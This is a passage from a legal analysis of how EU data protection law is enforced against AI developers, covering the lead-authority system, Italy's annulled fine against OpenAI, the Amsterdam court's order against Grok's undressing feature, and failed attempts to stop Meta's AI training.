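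On this reading, the DPC is the lead authority for the training even if all the decisions about it were made in San Francisco. A German authority could object that a lead authority is meant to be close to the people in charge, and that the DPC is not close to them here either. That is a fair point about the rule's purpose, but the wording of the GDPR favours the company.

Oddly, a company with a small presence in Europe can get a lead authority more easily than one with a larger presence. If the example company opened a sales office in Munich, it would have establishments in two countries and would have to prove that Dublin made the decisions about training. The table shows how the answer changes with the company's offices, assuming the processing is cross-border.

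| Offices in the EU | Where the company decides about training | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | San Francisco | No lead; every national authority can act |
| Dublin | San Francisco | The DPC leads, on the literal reading |
| Dublin and Munich | Dublin | The DPC leads |
| Dublin and Munich | Munich | Bavaria's authority leads |
| Dublin and Munich | San Francisco | No lead; every national authority can act |

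Anthropic has subsidiaries in France and Germany as well as Ireland, so it probably can't rely on the exception for a single establishment.

### How the lead reaches a decision

Other authorities still have a say when a company has a lead authority. Under Article 4(22), an authority is "concerned" if the company has an establishment in its country, if the processing substantially affects people living there, or if someone has complained to it. If a user in Hamburg complains to the Hamburg authority about the example company's training, Hamburg sends the complaint to Dublin but remains a concerned authority and can influence the outcome.

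Under Article 60, the DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to all the concerned authorities, which have four weeks to object. An objection must explain what is wrong with the draft and why it puts people's rights at risk. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If Hamburg objects and the DPC agrees, the DPC revises the draft and circulates it again for two weeks. If the DPC rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB.

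Under Article 65, the EDPB decides only the points in dispute. It needs a two-thirds majority within one month, or two months in a complex case, and after that a simple majority is enough. The DPC must then adopt a final decision that follows the EDPB's, normally within a month. If the authorities reject the complaint, Hamburg formally issues the rejection, so the user can challenge it in a German court.

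Other authorities can substantially change a lead authority's draft decision, as happened in the WhatsApp case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an investigation in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it circulated a draft decision proposing a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Other authorities objected, and in 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) found further violations and told the DPC to raise the fine, which was finally set at €225 million.

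In 2022 the EU's General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's request to annul the EDPB's decision, because it saw that decision as only a step towards the Irish decision, which WhatsApp could contest in Ireland. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026 (press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). It found that the EDPB's decision was the board's final position, legally bound the national authorities, and affected WhatsApp directly because the DPC had no discretion to depart from it. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the GDPR.

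A company in this position can now challenge the EDPB's decision in the EU courts and the lead authority's decision in the national courts. It has two months to bring the EU case. If it misses that deadline, it may be unable to dispute the EDPB's findings later in an Irish court, because EU law generally bars a party from challenging an EU decision indirectly when it could have done so directly.

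The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) quotes WhatsApp calling the EDPB an "unelected authority" that the courts should be able to hold to account. That demand is reasonable, since the EDPB can multiply a fine, but a second set of proceedings could mean a longer wait for the person who complained.

### New deadlines from April 2027

The GDPR sets deadlines for objections and for the EDPB, but none for the lead authority's investigation. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, adopted on 26 November 2025, adds some. It applies from 2 April 2027, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

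The adopted text, *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), covers most stages of a cross-border case:

- The authority that receives a complaint has six weeks to send it to the presumed lead, which has another six weeks to accept it or refer a dispute over the lead to the EDPB. If the presumed lead does neither, the authority that received the complaint must refer the matter itself.
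- Within three months of accepting a case, the lead must send the other authorities a summary of the main issues. They then have four weeks to comment.
- The lead must circulate a draft decision within 15 months of accepting the case. It can extend this once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. Simple cases have a limit of 12 months.
- After objections to the draft, the lead has three months to revise it or refer the dispute to the EDPB.

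A case about training on millions of people's posts would almost certainly not count as simple. If every authority used all the time allowed, a disputed complaint could take more than three years. The DPC took two years to produce its WhatsApp draft, which would have been within the extended limit. The 15 months start when the lead accepts a complaint, so it is unclear when they start if the lead opens an investigation on its own initiative, as the DPC did with WhatsApp.

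A decision is still valid if the authority misses a deadline, but the delay can count against the authority if a complainant sues it for failing to handle the complaint. If the lead misses an extended deadline for its draft, an authority that has already warned of a need to act may take temporary measures in its own country.

The early summary may matter more than the deadlines. Authorities that do not comment on the scope of an investigation at that stage will usually lose the right to object to it later. If they disagree about the scope of a complaint, the EDPB must settle the dispute before the investigation continues. In the example, Hamburg would have to insist early on that the DPC examine the training itself as well as the wording of the privacy policy.

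The rules on investigations cover only complaints lodged and investigations opened after the start date, so the 15-month limit does not apply to the Norwegian complaint about ChatGPT, which dates from March 2025. The new rules for EDPB disputes would still apply if the DPC referred the case to the EDPB after April 2027.

The EU is also negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a broader package of amendments to its digital laws. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, make AI training easier and change the rules on cookies. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission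 proposed giving companies 96 hours to report a data breach. None of these changes concerns how authorities identify the lead authority, but an easier rule on training could help the example company defend itself, whichever authority leads.

### The dispute over Ireland

The DPC leads for most of the big American technology companies because their European head offices are in Ireland. Critics say that this rewards companies for basing themselves in a country with a lenient, slow regulator. Gentile and Lynskey (2022) argue in *Deficient by design?* that the problem lies in how the GDPR divides work among authorities, as well as in how individual authorities behave.

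Critics can point to the gap between the fines the DPC proposed and those it imposed. WhatsApp's fine was more than four times the top of the DPC's proposed range. In 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record under the GDPR, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Its draft decision had contained no fine, and the EDPB ordered it to impose one. These cases are good evidence that other authorities wanted tougher action against some of the largest companies, but weaker evidence about the DPC's work in general, because only disputed drafts reach the EDPB.

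Ireland is also often criticised for collecting little of the money it fines companies. Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026) puts the amount collected at €17.5 million out of more than €4 billion. The DPC can't collect a fine while the company is appealing against it, and the largest fines have gone to court, so the low total is better evidence of how long appeals take than of the regulator's unwillingness to punish.

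The DPC's defenders can reply that no other European authority has imposed fines on this scale, and that differences in national procedure cause much of the delay. MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* treats such differences as a main cause, and the 2025 regulation is meant to reduce them. Critics who think the DPC is simply reluctant to act will expect less from the regulation, since the DPC will still write the first draft of decisions in the cases it leads.

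The DPC makes a different case for itself in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Besides formal investigations, it holds voluntary talks with companies while they are still designing a product, to reduce risks before the European launch. It reports a large increase in talks about AI. Preventing a violation is better than fining a company years later, and both Google and Meta have delayed AI products in Europe after such talks. But outsiders see little of these discussions, so they cannot easily tell whether the DPC won a real change or the company would have made it anyway.

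The charge that companies chose Ireland for its regulator is more plausible against OpenAI and Anthropic than against Google and Facebook. Google and Facebook set up in Dublin years before the one-stop-shop began in 2018, so they cannot have gone there for it. OpenAI and Anthropic arrived later, when the DPC's reputation was well known, though Dublin had other attractions too.

The EDPB's guidelines state that the GDPR does not permit forum shopping. In practice, this prohibition applies to companies that only pretend to make their decisions in Dublin. The GDPR still allows a developer to choose its regulator by giving its Dublin office real control over European data.

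## What happens when a company sets up in Europe during an investigation

A company with no office in the EU when an investigation begins may open one before it ends, and the GDPR has no rule for this. The new office may give the company a lead authority, and the case may then have to move to that authority even if another has already done most of the work. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, held that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, should have transferred its case against OpenAI to Ireland, and annulled the Garante's €15 million fine for that reason.

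### The Italian case against OpenAI

The order of events decided the case:

- On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had no establishment in the EU.
- On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy.
- On 24 March 2023, OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary.
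- On 30 March 2023, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April on nine conditions, one of which was an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.
- On 26 January 2024, the Garante notified OpenAI of formal proceedings.
- On 15 February 2024, the DPC told OpenAI that it recognised the Irish subsidiary as its establishment under the GDPR.
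- On 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.
- On 21 March 2025, the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. OpenAI's appeal had already suspended the campaign automatically.
- On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision and released the guarantee.

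The dates are weak evidence that OpenAI went to Ireland to escape the Garante. OpenAI formed the subsidiary six days before the ban and told the Garante that it had been preparing to do so before the software fault. Its privacy policy of 15 December 2023 was due to take effect on 15 February 2024, so OpenAI had probably planned the change before the formal proceedings began. By December, though, the Garante had been investigating for more than eight months, and dealing with a single regulator would have been an obvious attraction. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that the judge made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

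### How the Garante divided the charges

When the Garante fined OpenAI in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), it accepted that the DPC had become the lead authority, and it sent part of the case to Dublin. It reasoned that Article 55 of the GDPR makes each authority competent on its own territory, and that OpenAI had no EU establishment that could change this until 15 February 2024. The Garante agreed that a pending case must move once a lead authority appears, but only if the infringement is still going on. It considered itself competent for infringements that had already ended.

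The Garante took this distinction from the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which covers companies whose EU office opens, moves or closes during a case. The EDPB describes a "continuing" infringement as one act or omission that lasts for some time, and a "continuous" one as a series of similar acts. The Garante sorted its charges as follows:

| Charge | When the infringement ended, according to the Garante | Authority |
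|---|---|---|
| Not reporting the data breach to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | Garante |
| Not identifying a legal basis for training before processing began | 30 November 2022 | Garante |
| Telling people too little about the use of their data | 30 November 2022 | Garante |
| Having no age checks | 30 November 2022 | Garante |
| Not running the media campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | Garante |
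| Relying on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent, for training | Still going on | DPC |
| Producing false information about people | Still going on | DPC |

Some of these classifications are hard to defend. The Garante treated the infringement over missing age checks as complete on the day ChatGPT launched, yet when calculating the fine it counted the same infringement as lasting four months, until its own ban ended it. The Garante would have kept the charge on either date, but the inconsistency shows how uncertain the classification is.

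The Garante also split the question of OpenAI's legal basis for training with Ireland's DPC. The Garante would decide whether OpenAI had chosen a basis in time, and the DPC would decide whether that basis was valid. The two authorities could easily have reached inconsistent conclusions.

### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI argued that the whole case should have gone to Ireland, and the judge agreed. The GDPR does not cover a change of establishment during a case, so the judge relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, treating it as authoritative though not a primary source of EU law. In the EDPB's view, "every pending proceeding" moves to the country where the company has set up, as long as no authority has reached a final decision. The Garante decided the case more than eight months after the DPC recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, so on this view it no longer had the power to do so.

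In its main reply, the Garante relied on paragraph 16 of the opinion, where the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to" continuing or continuous infringements. The judge thought the word "mainly" showed that the opinion also covered finished infringements. On this reading, the EDPB was only noting that long infringements are the most likely to overlap with a change of establishment.

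This is the least convincing part of the judgment. "Mainly" does leave room for other cases, but the EDPB explained that it used the word because an establishment can change only if the infringement takes place over some time. That explanation makes sense if the EDPB was thinking of changes during an infringement, but it does not fit a company that opens an office after the infringement has ended and before the authority decides.

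Other evidence supports the Garante's reading. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the EDPB's ChatGPT task force addressed the transfer of cases in a footnote to its May 2024 report. The footnote, too, referred to infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". The judge did not discuss the footnote.

The judge's better argument was that an authority must know whether it is competent before it examines what a company did. If competence depended on whether each infringement had ended, the authority would have to examine the merits first. The answer would often be uncertain, and several authorities could end up with parts of the same case, as happened here. The date of an authority's final decision is much easier to establish.

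This argument is stronger for some charges than others. A company normally has 72 hours to report a data breach, so it is easy to work out when the deadline passed. But suppose the example company unlawfully trained a model on German users' posts before opening its Dublin office. The infringement might have ended with the training run, or it might continue as long as the company offers the model. Under the Garante's rule, the company and a German authority would have to settle that difficult question to find out who could hear the case.

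The judge gave several other reasons:

- The Garante had argued that the law in force at the time of an infringement should decide who is competent. The judge replied that the law had not changed, only the facts.
- Other authorities with cases against OpenAI had sent their files to the DPC.
- No exception to the one-stop-shop applied. The case did not affect people in Italy alone, the Garante had not used the GDPR's urgent procedure for the fine, and the DPC had not declined the case.
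- In two earlier rulings, Italy's Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil cases, had linked the Garante's power to fine to a company's presence in Italy. OpenAI had none.

The argument from the Cassation rulings is too broad. If the Garante needed the company to have a presence in Italy, it could never fine a foreign company that serves Italians only online, although Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers such companies. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the judge's view that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024.

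The judge accepted OpenAI's first ground of appeal and so did not decide the other nine. These included whether the GDPR applied to ChatGPT from its launch, whether OpenAI had committed the infringements, and whether the fine was too high. The judgment is therefore not evidence either way on whether OpenAI broke the law. Each side had to pay its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

### Whether any authority can still act

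Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judgment may leave nobody able to act on the launch of ChatGPT. The judge explained why the Garante had lost jurisdiction over the case but not how the DPC could have gained it. In their view, a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so it cannot extend to conduct that ended before the establishment existed. They warn that a company such as DeepSeek could end a dozen national investigations by opening an EU office just before the first fine.

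The data breach is the clearest example, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). OpenAI's deadline to report it passed on 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI formed its Irish company.

The text of the GDPR gives them some support. A lead authority handles only cross-border processing, which for a company with one EU establishment means processing "in the context of the activities" of that establishment. Nothing OpenAI did in November 2022 seems to meet that definition, since its Irish company did not yet exist.

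But this reading would also have saved the Garante's fine. If the launch was not cross-border processing, the one-stop-shop never applied to it, and Article 55 still let each authority act on its own territory. Christakis and Monga would presumably welcome that result, because they think who can act should depend on whether the breach had ended. The gap appears only if Italian courts follow the Rome judgment while Irish courts follow Christakis and Monga. Either approach, applied consistently across the EU, would leave at least one authority in charge.

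Someone who accepts the Rome judgment can best reply that the EDPB clearly expected the new lead authority to be able to finish the case. Opinion 8/2019 covers investigations that began when a company had no EU office. The EDPB wrote that such a case "will continue" under the new lead and that evidence gathered by the previous authority remains usable. Much of that evidence would inevitably concern conduct from before the office opened. The EDPB also chose the final decision as the cut-off partly to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself the lead.

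The law firm ADVANT Nctm also expects the DPC to take over, writing that the file "merely changes hands" (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). That is the more natural reading of the EDPB's opinion, but it is less certain for infringements that had completely ended, for the same reasons that the judge's reading of "mainly" is doubtful. The opinion also does not bind an Irish court, where OpenAI could argue that the DPC has no power over the launch.

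Even if the DPC has the power, two of the charges would be awkward for it to pursue and are the most likely to lapse. OpenAI reported the data breach on time, but to the DPC, so the DPC would have to penalise the company for failing to send the same report to the Garante. The DPC would also have little reason to punish OpenAI for not agreeing the content of an Italian media campaign with an Italian authority.

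The charges about training, transparency and children matter to far more people. The DPC can examine OpenAI's current conduct on all three as lead authority, whoever is right about 2022. But it would be ruling on a different version of the product, and people whose data OpenAI used at the launch might never learn whether that use was lawful.

Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question. Until it does, courts elsewhere can disagree with the Rome ruling, which came from a single judge of first instance.

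The annulment may not be final. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante received the ruling on 19 March 2026 without the reasons and could not yet assess whether to appeal. The reasons became public on 28 May, and in early June PPC Land reported that the Garante could still go to the Court of Cassation. Neither PPC Land nor ADVANT Nctm mentioned an appeal or a DPC investigation into the launch period, though ADVANT Nctm presumed that the DPC would take up the charges. An appeal or investigation could have begun since, so it is worth checking for both before relying on the judgment.

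### Whether the Irish office was enough

The judge treated the DPC's letter as proof that OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, and dated the establishment from the letter. This approach is convenient but not obviously right, because the GDPR has no formal procedure for recognising an establishment, and OpenAI Ireland could have become one before or after February 2024. The judgment does not cover who worked there or what they did in the eleven months between the company's formation and the letter.

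In Opinion 8/2019, the EDPB sought to prevent forum shopping by having companies prove that a move was effective and made "with a lasting purpose". It also called on authorities to check for artificial changes intended to put a case before a different regulator. The Garante quoted this passage, but only to reject OpenAI's argument that reporting the data breach to the DPC had been enough. It did not dispute that the DPC was the lead authority from February 2024, so the judge had less reason to investigate the move.

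The judge also did not ask where OpenAI made its decisions about personal data. This may not have mattered, because the test in Opinion 04/2024 is for companies with more than one EU establishment, and OpenAI had only OpenAI Ireland. The Rome judgment is therefore a poor guide for a developer with several EU establishments.

### What regulators and companies can do about timing

A regulator investigating a company with no EU office should assume that the company may open one. The Garante took 19 months from its first order to its fine. The Garante could have anticipated the change, because OpenAI had formed the Irish company in March 2023 and its December privacy policy gave the start date of the new arrangements.

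A regulator can reduce the risk by deciding the simple charges first. By the end of May 2023, the Garante knew that it had not received a report of the data breach and that OpenAI had not run the campaign on the agreed terms. It could have heard OpenAI's defence on those two charges and issued a final decision that year. The fine would probably have been smaller, but under the judge's reasoning the later recognition would not have affected it.

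An authority can also impose interim measures before a company changes its regulator. The March 2023 ban took effect immediately, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks to have it lifted. The judge annulled only the November 2024 decision, and under Opinion 8/2019 whatever an authority did while it was competent remains valid. Interim measures can therefore have lasting effects even if the case later passes to another regulator, though they settle less than a final decision on whether the company broke the law.

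Once a lead authority exists and the new office is genuine, the first authority will usually do better to hand the lead the whole file. It can still object to the lead's draft decision, as other authorities did in the WhatsApp case. The Garante sent the DPC only two issues and spent its effort defending the rest in court. An authority that doubts the office is genuine should challenge that at once by asking who works there and what they control.

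Recognition helps a company most when several authorities are investigating it and none has reached a final decision. OpenAI was in this position in early 2024. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, authorities in Spain, Poland and France and several in Germany had opened investigations in spring 2023. By March 2026, none of them had issued a final decision about the launch period.

Recognition helps a company less if it faces only one small case, and it has disadvantages. A lead authority's decision can cover users across the EU, while an authority acting alone is limited to its own territory. An EU office also gives the authority something to enforce against, which the EDPB counted as an advantage of moving cases to the new lead authority.

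An application for recognition will not help the company if it is still pending when a national authority decides, so ADVANT Nctm treats the speed of recognition as strategic. The company should also keep records of when staff in the new office began doing real work, because another court might not accept a regulator's letter as enough proof. Setting up before launch would be safer still. If OpenAI had had a working Irish office in November 2022, the DPC would have been the lead authority from the first day, and the Garante would have needed an exception to the one-stop-shop to impose its ban.

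## Ways to act without the lead authority

The one-stop-shop limits only data protection authorities, and only when they enforce the GDPR. It does not stop a court from hearing a GDPR claim or a competition authority from applying competition law. A data protection authority that is not the lead can still act in a local case or an emergency.

| Route | Who can use it | When it is open | What it can produce |
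|---|---|---|---|
| Local case, GDPR Article 56(2) | A data protection authority other than the lead | The matter concerns only an office in its country, or substantially affects only people there | A full decision, including a fine |
| Urgent measures, GDPR Article 66 | A data protection authority other than the lead | Exceptional circumstances call for immediate action | A ban in its own country for up to three months |
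| Civil suit, GDPR Article 79(2) | An affected person | The person lives in the country, or the company has an establishment there | Damages, and a ban if national law allows one |
| Action by an organisation, GDPR Article 80 and the Representative Actions Directive | A nonprofit or an approved consumer body | National law lets it sue, or affected people authorise it | A ban, and sometimes damages for many people |
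| Consumer or competition law | A national consumer or competition authority | The conduct breaks that law in its market | A ban, binding promises or a fine |

### Local cases and emergencies

If the lead authority decides within three weeks to take over a local case, the authority that reported it can submit a draft decision, which the lead must give serious weight.

The example company's false statement harms one Dutch resident, but the DPC could reasonably reply that the case isn't local because the same model invents facts about people all over Europe. The Norwegian complaint about ChatGPT also concerned one person, and the DPC ended up with it. Article 56(2) is more useful against a product that a company offers in only one country. Trying it delays an authority by little more than three weeks.

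Article 66 lets an authority act faster and more forcefully. If it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can impose a temporary ban in its own territory without going through the lead authority first. The ban lasts at most three months unless the EDPB adopts an urgent decision, which it does by simple majority within two weeks of a request.

Two earlier cases against Meta's services show when a ban is likely to last. In May 2021 Hamburg's authority banned Facebook from using the data of German WhatsApp users for its own purposes, then asked the EDPB for a lasting, Europe-wide ban. The EDPB refused because it did not have enough evidence of an infringement or of urgency, and asked the DPC to investigate. In July 2023 Norway's authority banned Meta from targeting advertising at people based on their behaviour without consent, with a fine of one million kroner a day. That October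 the EDPB told the DPC to impose a ban across the whole European Economic Area. The DPC had already found that Meta lacked a valid legal basis for the advertising, so Norway did not have to prove the infringement from scratch. An authority worried about a new AI product will rarely have an earlier finding like this to rely on.

### Suing where the affected person lives

Article 79(2) of the GDPR lets people sue a controller, or a company that processes data for it, either in an EU country where the company they are suing has an establishment or in the EU country where they live. This right does not depend on the company having a lead authority or an EU office. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a Hungarian case, that a person may complain to an authority and sue the controller at the same time. The Dutch resident could therefore go to a Dutch court without waiting for the DPC.

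People can seek damages in a local court, but the sums are often small. The Court of Justice requires no minimum level of harm, though claimants must prove that they suffered some. In November 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 might be right for simply losing control of data in a Facebook leak. Falsely saying that someone was convicted of murder should lead to a much larger award, but many awards would not cover a lawyer's fee. The GDPR itself gives people no right to a court order against future unlawful processing. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that national law may provide one, so the chance of getting an order depends on the country.

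An organisation can spread these costs. Under Article 80(1), people can authorise a nonprofit to act for them. Article 80(2) lets each EU country allow nonprofits to act without anyone's authorisation, but not to claim damages. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a German consumer federation could sue Meta without identifying a specific person whose rights Meta had violated.

The Representative Actions Directive has applied to new cases since June 2023 and covers breaches of many EU consumer laws, including the GDPR. An approved organisation can seek a ban without proving that anyone lost money, and it can also seek compensation. Each country decides whether its own residents must sign up for a compensation claim or are included unless they opt out, but residents of other countries must always sign up.

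The directive protects consumers, so it would suit the example company's German users but is a poor fit for the Dutch resident, who never used the chatbot. Dutch law has a broader rule that lets a foundation act for anyone whose interests its charter covers. The organisation bears the risk of losing, and a full lawsuit can be slow. Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) mentions a Dutch collective case that took more than two years even though it sought only a ban. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, therefore asked for an urgent order when it sued over Grok.

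### The Amsterdam ruling on Grok

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit posted images with Grok. People used it to undress real women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, but Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits thought they were moving too slowly.

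Offlimits sent a demand letter on 4 February 2026, asked for a hearing on 19 February and won on 26 March, seven weeks after the letter. It sued X.AI LLC, the American company that then provided Grok, and the two companies that run X. X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, operates the network in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, and X Corp., in Texas, operates it elsewhere.

Offlimits wanted to stop Grok from undressing real people without their consent, and from producing sexual images of children, including children who do not exist. An image of an invented child is not necessarily anyone's personal data, so the GDPR could not support the whole case. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the judge had jurisdiction on these grounds:

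| Company | Undressing real people | Sexual images of children |
|---|---|---|
| X.AI LLC, California | GDPR Article 79(2) | Dutch rule on connected claims |
| X Corp., Texas | Dutch rule on connected claims | Dutch rule on connected claims, but not for distribution abroad |
| X Internet Unlimited Company, Ireland | GDPR Article 79(2) | Brussels I bis Article 7(2) |

The judge used Article 79(2) against the companies that described themselves as controllers in their privacy policies. X's policy names the Dublin company, and xAI's European policy names X.AI LLC. The judge wrote that the affected person was "in this case" Offlimits. This is odd, because a foundation has no personal data. The better explanation is that Offlimits was acting for affected people who live in the Netherlands.

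Article 7(2) of Brussels I bis lets someone sue an EU company where the harmful event occurs. It covered the Dublin company because the alleged harm was in the Netherlands. It does not apply to companies from outside the EU, so for the remaining claims against the American companies the judge relied on Article 7 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure. Once a Dutch court has jurisdiction over one defendant, this article lets it hear closely connected claims against the others. The Texan company was therefore in the case only because of its links to the other two.

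The GDPR applied directly to the images of real people. The judge applied Dutch law to the ordinary tort claims because both sides had argued as if it governed the case. The judge treated this as an agreed choice of law, which Article 14 of Rome II allows. Offlimits had argued that Dutch law applied because the damage happened in the Netherlands, but the judge did not need to decide that point. The ruling is therefore weak authority if a developer argues that another country's law applies.

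The companies argued that their safeguards, tightened in January, already made such images impossible. They also argued that nobody could guarantee full compliance, which the judge found hard to reconcile with the first claim. Three days before the hearing, Offlimits had used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photo of a real man, with no check that he had consented. That left enough doubt about the safeguards to justify a ban. The companies replied that users, not Grok, make the images, but the judge held that X.AI controls what the tool can do and is the right party to prevent abuse. The judge did not decide whether the companies were themselves liable for the images.

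### Why the order reaches beyond the Netherlands

The ban on digitally undressing people protects residents of the Netherlands wherever the user is, so geoblocking, which switches a feature off only for users in certain places, would not be enough. Someone in Brazil could still upload a photo of a woman from Utrecht, and the judge reasoned that she would suffer the damage at home even if the image circulated only abroad.

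Offlimits (2026) concludes that Grok can no longer offer the feature anywhere, because it does not check where the people in photos live. That is a fair description of the practical effect, but the order does not ban the feature worldwide. X.AI could also comply if Grok reliably recognised Dutch residents or confirmed that they had consented, but refusing to undress anyone is much easier.

The ban on sexual images of children applies to X.AI only in the Netherlands. It does not apply to X Corp., because X Corp. does not offer X there and an invented child has no home where damage could occur. X Corp. must stop offering Grok on X only while Grok breaches the ban on undressing Dutch residents, whereas the Dublin company must stop while Grok breaches either ban. Offlimits' announcement that it won all its claims therefore slightly overstates the result.

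Each company must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day, or part of a day, on which it disobeys, up to €10 million. A company reaches its cap after 100 days of breach, and all three together could owe €30 million. Under Dutch law, penalties start only once the company has been formally served with the judgment. If a company had been served on 26 March and never complied, it would have reached the cap on 3 July 2026. The ban would continue after that, but Offlimits would have to ask a court for a new penalty.

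The cap is small for a company that, according to the summons, had just raised $20 billion. But the case was cheaper to bring than most litigation of this size. The judge ordered the companies to pay €2,226.57 in costs, a standard amount that probably covers only a fraction of what Offlimits' lawyers charged or could have charged.

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that the companies had appealed, which they would normally have had to do within four weeks, or that Offlimits had collected a penalty. The companies may have complied, or Offlimits may not have tried to collect, so the lack of reports is not evidence that Grok stopped producing the images. The order is also provisional, and a court hearing the full case could reach a different conclusion.

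### The failed attempts to stop Meta's AI training

In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public posts by adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation in western Germany, sent a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an urgent ban on 12 May, according to heise's *Urgent decision*. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May.

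In the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court accepted that the organisation could sue on behalf of users living in Germany and that Article 79(2) gave German courts jurisdiction over Meta's Irish company. The organisation also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms. The court found that it had jurisdiction over that claim under Article 7(2) of Brussels I bis, because Meta was deliberately using the data of people in Germany.

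The organisation argued that Meta needed users' consent, but it lost on the merits. After a quick review, the court found that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest in training the model. Meta had offered users a way to object and had taken steps to remove identifying details.

The Digital Markets Act restricts combining a person's data from different services. The court read this as covering only the deliberate linking of data about the same person, not the mixing of Facebook and Instagram posts in one large training set. It acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and noted that in urgent proceedings it could not ask the European Commission for an opinion or refer the question to the Court of Justice.

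The DPC had already examined Meta's training plans, which Meta had paused in 2024 after the DPC raised concerns. It asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, collected comments from other authorities, and recommended further safeguards. It then let the training go ahead and told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. These steps did not bind the Cologne court, but they made it harder to argue that the training was clearly unlawful.

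Hamburg's data protection authority disagreed with the DPC and opened an urgent procedure. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) reported that Meta had until 26 May to reply and that the authority intended to ban training on German users' data for at least three months. An authority acting alone can impose a ban of at most three months, so a longer one would have needed the EDPB's support. Hamburg dropped the procedure within days of the Cologne judgment because it preferred a joint European review of Meta's training.

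The judgment is final (Loschelder, 2025), but it settles only the request for an urgent ban. Meta began training on 27 May. An ordinary lawsuit could still have followed, but probably too late to keep people's posts out of that model, since data is very difficult to remove after training.

Delay can also defeat a claim. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, later asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein for a similar ban. In August 2025 the court refused because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent.

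Offlimits had stronger facts than the claimants in the Meta cases because it could show ongoing harm, and the companies agreed that nobody should use Grok in this way. The Cologne case depended on a disputed balance of interests, and the lead authority had chosen not to intervene. Urgent proceedings are better suited to deciding whether a safeguard works than to settling a new question about whether AI training is lawful.

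### Consumer and competition authorities

Consumer and competition authorities do not need a GDPR exception, because they enforce different laws. In 2025 Italy's AGCM, which enforces both consumer and competition law, investigated whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. It did not matter which authority led on data protection, or whether DeepSeek had an office in Europe.

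The AGCM used competition law against Meta, opening an investigation in July 2025 into whether the company had abused its position in messaging by building its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. Meta then adopted terms that barred companies whose main product was an AI chatbot from offering it through WhatsApp's business service. In December 2025 the AGCM ordered Meta to suspend those terms in Italy while it finished the investigation, because they might harm competitors in ways a later decision could not repair. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from the terms.

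Competition law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and an interim order can take effect long before a final decision. But the authority must usually prove that the company is dominant, which would be hard against most AI developers. Meta was vulnerable because of WhatsApp, not because Meta AI dominated the chatbot market. The order protected rival chatbots but would not help someone whose data Meta had misused.

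The European Commission can also open its own competition case, after which national authorities normally lose the power to apply EU competition law to the same conduct. When it opened an investigation of WhatsApp's terms in December 2025, it covered the European Economic Area except Italy, which it left to the AGCM.

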